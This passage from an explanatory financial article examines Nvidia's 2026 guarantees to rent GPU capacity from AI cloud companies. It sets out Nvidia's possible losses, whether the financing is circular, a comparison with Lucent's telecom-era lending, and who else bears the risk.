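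Another possible measure is the revenue share, which Kress said could bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term. In the earlier example, Nvidia would earn $258 million a year from Sharon AI's 40,000 GPUs, so it would need about 19 such clusters to collect $5 billion a year. Even $5 billion would be less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's forecast revenue.

Figures on the final users would be more informative. Neoclouds could report how much of their capacity hyperscalers and AI labs rent, and Nvidia could publish estimates for its largest indirect customers. The first useful evidence may come from Sharon AI's customer list once the Melbourne cluster opens. Nvidia would gain eight new sources of demand if eight startups each rented 5,000 of the cluster's 40,000 GPUs, but possibly none if a single AI lab rented them all.

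## What does Nvidia risk, and is the financing circular?

Nvidia could afford to pay everything it has promised under the July offer. The greater danger is that it would have to pay just as its chip sales were falling. Critics call the financing circular because Nvidia helps fund purchases of its own products. That criticism applies more to its investments in customers than to the July guarantee, which loses Nvidia money unless other customers rent the GPUs.

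### What the large numbers count

The closest figure for Nvidia's exposure under the July offer is $36 billion, which its report for the quarter to 26 July gives for "AI cloud agreements". In these agreements, Nvidia promises to rent capacity from clouds that buy its hardware. The report's description matches the offer, including the possible revenue share, but the total may include older promises such as the one to CoreWeave. The figure is also close to the most Nvidia could owe, because it owes less whenever other customers use the capacity.

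Two clouds, Sharon AI and Firmus, could account for most of the $36 billion. Sharon AI's guarantee is worth $4.88 billion. If Firmus had the same average floor price as Sharon AI for all 170,000 of its chips over six years, its guarantee would be worth about $20.8 billion.

In November, Tunguz reported $32 billion of direct agreements with neoclouds, within $102 billion of lease and cloud commitments. The $32 billion is probably the same measure as the $36 billion, taken three months later. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which equals $390 billion of supply orders, $118 billion of guarantees and this $32 billion. The $32 billion could instead be cloud capacity Nvidia rents for its own research, which stood at $29 billion in July, but those rentals wouldn't belong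 in that total.

If the two figures match, Nvidia's promises to AI clouds shrank by $4 billion in a quarter. Customers of Sharon AI and Firmus can't have caused the fall, because neither cloud had switched on its guaranteed GPUs. Nvidia may have reduced or dropped a deal around the time of the reported pause.

The $118 billion is the maximum Nvidia could owe under a different kind of promise, to pay if tenants default on their data-centre leases. That maximum was $108.5 billion a quarter earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Up to $105 billion of it supports OpenAI's campus in Ohio, which is unrelated to the July offer. That guarantee takes effect in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year starting in early 2028. It covers parts of the rent and power bills, shrinks over each 20-year lease, and ends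 early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

In July, Nvidia's guarantees outside the OpenAI project totaled only $3.5 billion, and the clouds had put $712 million in escrow to protect Nvidia. Those guarantees grew to $13 billion in the same quarter that Nvidia reportedly paused some of the July deals. Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, because the OpenAI leases, by far the largest part, had not begun.

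The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* combines several of these promises. Parekh breaks the total into $164.5 billion of guarantees and commitments and more than $7 billion of investments in AI clouds. The first part matches three entries in Nvidia's July-quarter report:

$36 billion of AI cloud agreements + $20 billion of leases + $108.5 billion of guarantees = $164.5 billion

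The $20 billion is for data centres that Nvidia has leased and expects to pass on to other companies. If nobody takes them over, Nvidia will have to pay the rent itself for about 15 years.

The headline total therefore overstates Nvidia's support for neoclouds, because $105 billion of it is a guarantee for OpenAI, an AI lab. Without that guarantee, the total is about $66.5 billion. It falls to about $46.5 billion without the $20 billion of leases, since Nvidia hasn't said who will take them.

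Even larger totals include Nvidia's own purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* counts $279 billion of orders for memory, manufacturing and other supplies as guarantees. Tunguz reached $581 billion in August by also counting $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds. Nvidia can lose money on the supplies and shares, but neither is a guarantee.

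| Amount | Date | What it counts | Part of the July offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36 billion | July 2026 | Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | Mostly or entirely |
| $32 billion | October 2026 | Probably the same promises | Mostly or entirely |
| $102 billion | October 2026 | Leases and cloud commitments, including the $32 billion | Only the $32 billion, at most |
| $118 billion | October 2026 | Guarantees, mostly for OpenAI's campus | No |
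| $171.5 billion | July to October 2026 | AI cloud agreements, some leases, guarantees and investments | Only the $36 billion, at most |
| $390 billion | October 2026 | Orders from Nvidia's suppliers | No |

### How much could Nvidia lose on idle GPUs?

Suppose Sharon AI can't find customers for any of its 40,000 guaranteed GPUs. Nvidia has to pay an average floor price of $2.33 per GPU-hour and can rent them to somebody else for only $1.50. Its yearly loss would be:

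($2.33 − $1.50) × 40,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours = about $291 million

If Nvidia could neither rent out the GPUs nor use them, it would lose the whole floor payment, about $816 million a year. Using them for its own research would reduce the loss only if Nvidia needed the computing. If it could have rented the same kind of GPU elsewhere for $1.50 an hour, using these would offset only $1.50 of the $2.33 it pays per GPU-hour.

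Nvidia's losses would probably be concentrated in the early years rather than spread evenly, because the floor starts high and falls. In the earlier example based on figures from Nishball and colleagues, the floor drops from $3.68 in the first year to about $1.35 in the sixth. If rents stayed at $1.50 under a floor like this, Nvidia would lose about $764 million in the first year and nothing in the last. It would lose roughly $1.9 billion in total, more than two-thirds of it in the first two years. A glut in 2027 or 2028 would therefore hurt Nvidia much more than the ordinary decline in rents as the GPUs age.

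That loss would be bigger than the profit on the original sale. By the earlier estimate, Nvidia would receive about $1.8 billion for Sharon AI's hardware. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, its profit would be $1.35 billion before research and other expenses.

The table uses the same method to give a rough estimate of Nvidia's loss on all $36 billion if no cloud finds any customers and Nvidia recovers $1.50 of every $2.33 it pays. The yearly payments come from Nvidia's July-quarter report.

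| Nvidia's fiscal year ending in January | Maximum payment to clouds | Loss after renting out the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2029 | $8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2030 | $7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2031 | $6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2032 and later | $9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $36 billion | About $12.8 billion |

Nvidia could absorb the $12.8 billion loss. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to October. The loss would be about a fifth of that, spread over several years. Even the largest yearly payment, with nothing recovered, would equal about 11 days of profit at that quarter's rate. In late July Nvidia also held about $56.6 billion in cash and US government debt, more than the entire $36 billion.

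### Losses that arrive together

Rents would fall to $1.50 only if there were far more GPUs than needed, and clouds with idle GPUs don't order more. Nvidia would then be paying floor prices while selling fewer chips, and its revenue share would be close to zero. Financiers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a promise becomes expensive when the company that made it is earning less.

Nvidia could also make the glut worse by renting out the idle GPUs at $1.50. It would then compete with clouds trying to charge more, and some of those clouds might need the floor price too. Nvidia could avoid this by using the GPUs itself or leaving them idle, but it would recover less of its money.

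Lost chip sales would probably cost Nvidia far more than the backstop would. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the October quarter. A 10 per cent fall in those sales would cost it about $8 billion of gross profit a quarter, or $32 billion a year. In the worst year in the table, the backstop would add less than $3 billion to that loss.

The supply orders are a bigger risk for the same reason. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, but a 5 per cent loss on the $390 billion would be $19.5 billion. Its investments would probably fall in value as well. Parekh puts the portfolio at nearly $100 billion, so a 20 per cent drop would cost Nvidia almost $20 billion. The July offer makes a downturn somewhat worse for Nvidia, which would be heavily exposed to one even without the offer.

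The Next Web claimed in July that the exposure would stay on the clouds' books, not Nvidia's. The claim is right about the loans, which the clouds owe, and the hardware, which they own. Nvidia's accounting also gives it some support, because the company lists its promises to AI clouds as future commitments in the notes to its accounts and doesn't count them as debt. Nvidia's balance sheet showed $91.3 billion of liabilities in July, while The Information tallied $164.5 billion of commitments and guarantees.

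But Nvidia still has to pay a commitment listed in the notes to its financial statements. So The Next Web's claim is wrong about the risk of weak demand, which the offer moves to Nvidia by design.

### Is Nvidia paying for its own sales?

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer money or credit, and the customer uses it to buy the supplier's products. The supplier reports the sale as revenue, even though it provided some of the money. Revenue can then grow faster than outside demand and stop growing when the supplier stops funding its customers.

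Nvidia's investments are the clearest example. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in a cloud company, which borrows another $300 million and spends all $400 million on Nvidia equipment. At a 75 per cent gross margin, Nvidia earns a gross profit of $300 million on the sale. Even if its shares in the cloud company became worthless, it would still be $200 million ahead, provided it couldn't have sold the same equipment to somebody else.

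Nvidia invested $42.4 billion in shares in the six months to July 2026, equal to 24 per cent of its revenue in that period and up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Not all the money went to customers, and those that received some also had other funding, so this does not mean that Nvidia funded a quarter of its own sales. But the amount is too large to dismiss the concern that the financing is circular.

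The July guarantee works differently because lenders and shareholders provide the money for the GPUs. If startups rent the GPUs, outside customers ultimately pay for them, although Nvidia's guarantee made the purchase possible.

The financing starts to become circular if those customers don't appear. If Nvidia had to rent Sharon AI's whole cluster for six years, it would pay the company about $4.88 billion, after receiving about $1.8 billion for the hardware. The difference would help Sharon AI pay for electricity, the data centre, other equipment and interest. Nvidia would get the use of the GPUs, but spending $4.88 billion to generate $1.8 billion in chip sales would be a very poor way to inflate its revenue. The deal makes sense for Nvidia only if it expects other customers to rent most of the capacity.

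Nvidia records revenue when it delivers the chips but makes any floor payments over the following six years. A run of bad deals could therefore raise its reported sales in 2027 and cost it money through 2033. Investors would have to check the notes to the accounts to see the problem early.

The rent could also be partly circular when Nvidia has invested in the startup that pays it. The startup might use Nvidia's money to rent GPUs from a guaranteed cloud, and that would look like outside demand. Nvidia's many venture investments make this possible, but nobody has published the guaranteed clouds' customer lists, which would show how common it is.

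OpenAI's Ohio campus has more of the features that critics worry about than the July offer does. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and guarantees part of its rent and power bills, and in return the campus will use almost only Nvidia equipment. OpenAI has huge numbers of users of its own, so its demand for computing is real, but it is unclear whether it would have rented so much, or chosen Nvidia for nearly all of it, without the guarantee.

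### Lucent and the telecom crash

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, new telephone and internet companies wanted to build networks but had little revenue, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy the equipment. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, nearly a quarter of its yearly revenue of about $34 billion.

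One of the borrowers was WinStar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of its purchases. WinStar still owed Lucent roughly $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance it about $90 million more. A trial court found that Lucent had pressed WinStar to buy equipment it did not yet need, and in 2009 an American appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million.

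Lucent lost sales and loan repayments at the same time, because the customers that couldn't repay also stopped buying. Its revenue fell to about $12 billion in 2002. The loans were only part of the cause, since even customers that had never borrowed from Lucent cut their orders.

The $32 billion that Nvidia guaranteed in July is about 8 per cent of the $424 billion of revenue that its results and forecast imply for the current fiscal year, a smaller share than Lucent's. Adding the $118 billion of lease guarantees raises the share to about 35 per cent, which is more than Lucent's. But most of the lease guarantees are for OpenAI and stretch over 20 years, while many of Lucent's customers failed within two or three years of borrowing.

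Nvidia is also much more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent's promises to customers were several times its profit in 2000, whereas in a single quarter Nvidia earned twice the $32 billion.

Customers were using Nvidia's GPUs in 2026, and rents were rising, whereas much of the fibre-optic cable laid during the telecom boom carried no traffic when the crash came. That is a good reason to expect fewer defaults in the near future, but a weaker one for 2029, when some of the largest floor payments fall due. Idle GPUs are also a worse asset than idle fibre, because a GPU that sits idle for three years loses much of its value, while later companies could use the fibre for decades.

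Lucent lent money and had to try to collect it from bankrupt customers, whereas Nvidia would get GPU time for its payments and could use or rent out that time. In the earlier example, it would recover $1.50 of every $2.33, or 64 per cent. But Lucent could refuse to lend WinStar more money when the business deteriorated, while Nvidia has agreed to its floor prices six years ahead.

### Kress's reply

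Kress rejects the comparison with supplier lending. She has said that Nvidia is "not making loans" and that independent lenders judge every deal.

The July offer isn't a loan from Nvidia, since the cloud borrows from someone else. Nvidia says in its post that the $500 billion for the August financing platforms is also meant to come from outside investors.

Nvidia does give some customers credit in another way, by letting them pay later. Tunguz calculated that customers' average time to pay rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, after staying between 43 and 46 days for two years. Customers owed Nvidia $63 billion in late July, up 64 per cent from late January. At that quarter's rate of sales, the 15 extra days amount to about $16 billion of credit.

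Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers, so the delay isn't evidence that Nvidia was lending to weak neoclouds. But the longer terms show that "not making loans" describes the July offer better than it describes all of Nvidia's dealings with customers.

Her point about independent lenders is only half convincing. A lender has a strong reason to check whether a cloud can install the GPUs on time and keep them running, because Nvidia may owe nothing if the cluster doesn't work. It has much less reason to check whether startups will want the GPUs, since Nvidia has promised to pay if they don't. Outside lenders are therefore a weak check on demand, which is what the circular-financing charge is about.

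Investment by the cloud's shareholders is a better indication of demand. They provide 20 to 30 per cent of the money and would make little or nothing if Nvidia were the only customer. Institutional funds put $1.6 billion into Sharon AI in the month of its Nvidia deal, so some outside investors evidently expected paying customers. Firmus, however, failed to float its shares in October, even with a guarantee from Nvidia. Neither case settles the question, because AI shares rose and fell for many other reasons.

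### How investors and analysts reacted

Nvidia's shares fell after the July announcement, but news about Meta's spare capacity came out the same day and could have lowered them on its own, so the fall is poor evidence that investors disliked the guarantee.

By August some commentators were worrying about the wider economy. Axios wrote that debt partly backed by Nvidia could fuel the AI boom and make it riskier, at a time when hyperscalers and neoclouds were already borrowing more. In October, The Information compared Nvidia to a central bank for companies that widen the market for its chips. The comparison is useful up to a point, but Nvidia can't create money in a crisis as a central bank can, and it would be trying to support its customers while its own income fell.

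Analysts were calmer about Nvidia's results in November. Kerravala called them solid and thought the company had shown it could operate without Huang, but said it had not yet shown who would set its direction. That matters for the guarantees because Kress, who oversees Nvidia's finances, is now also responsible for its growth as interim chief executive.

Blackwood noted that the data-centre business made up 93 per cent of sales, which leaves Nvidia with little other income to offset a fall in demand for AI computing. Tunguz worried instead that stricter terms for neoclouds would strengthen the hyperscalers. Both concerns are reasonable, because fewer guarantees would reduce Nvidia's losses in a downturn but could leave it with fewer buyers if hyperscalers switched to their own chips.

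### Who else would lose money?

If rents collapsed, a cloud's shareholders would suffer first. If Nvidia became the only customer, shareholders would wait six years to get back roughly what they had invested. Their shares would probably fall long before then. In one week of October, shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, another AI cloud, fell by 15 to 20 per cent, according to Parekh.

Investors who had lent to clouds without collateral lost money too. CoreWeave's bond yields rose above 15 per cent in the same month. When the return investors want rises from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, the price of a five-year bond paying 9.75 per cent falls from about 99 cents on the dollar to about 82 cents. Anyone who sold then would have lost about 17 per cent before counting interest.

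Lenders to a cloud in the July programme are safer, because Nvidia's payments should cover their loan when customers leave. Their main risk is that the cluster stops working, since Nvidia might then no longer owe the floor price. The GPUs would shut down if the cloud couldn't pay its electricity bill, so the lenders would have a strong incentive to take over the project company quickly and keep the power on.

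Pension funds and insurers could also lose money through the August platforms if the GPUs resold for less than expected.

Startups that rent GPUs could also lose money, and the guarantee does not cover them. A startup that pays monthly might keep its GPUs after its cloud failed, because the lenders would want the rent. One that had paid for a year in advance would be much worse off. For the 1,000 H100s in the earlier example, a cloud that failed after three months would still owe the startup about $15.5 million of GPU time. Whoever took over the cluster would earn nothing more from that contract but could rent the GPUs to somebody else. Unless the prepayment was held in escrow, the startup would probably have to claim the money in the cloud's bankruptcy while paying another cloud to continue its work.
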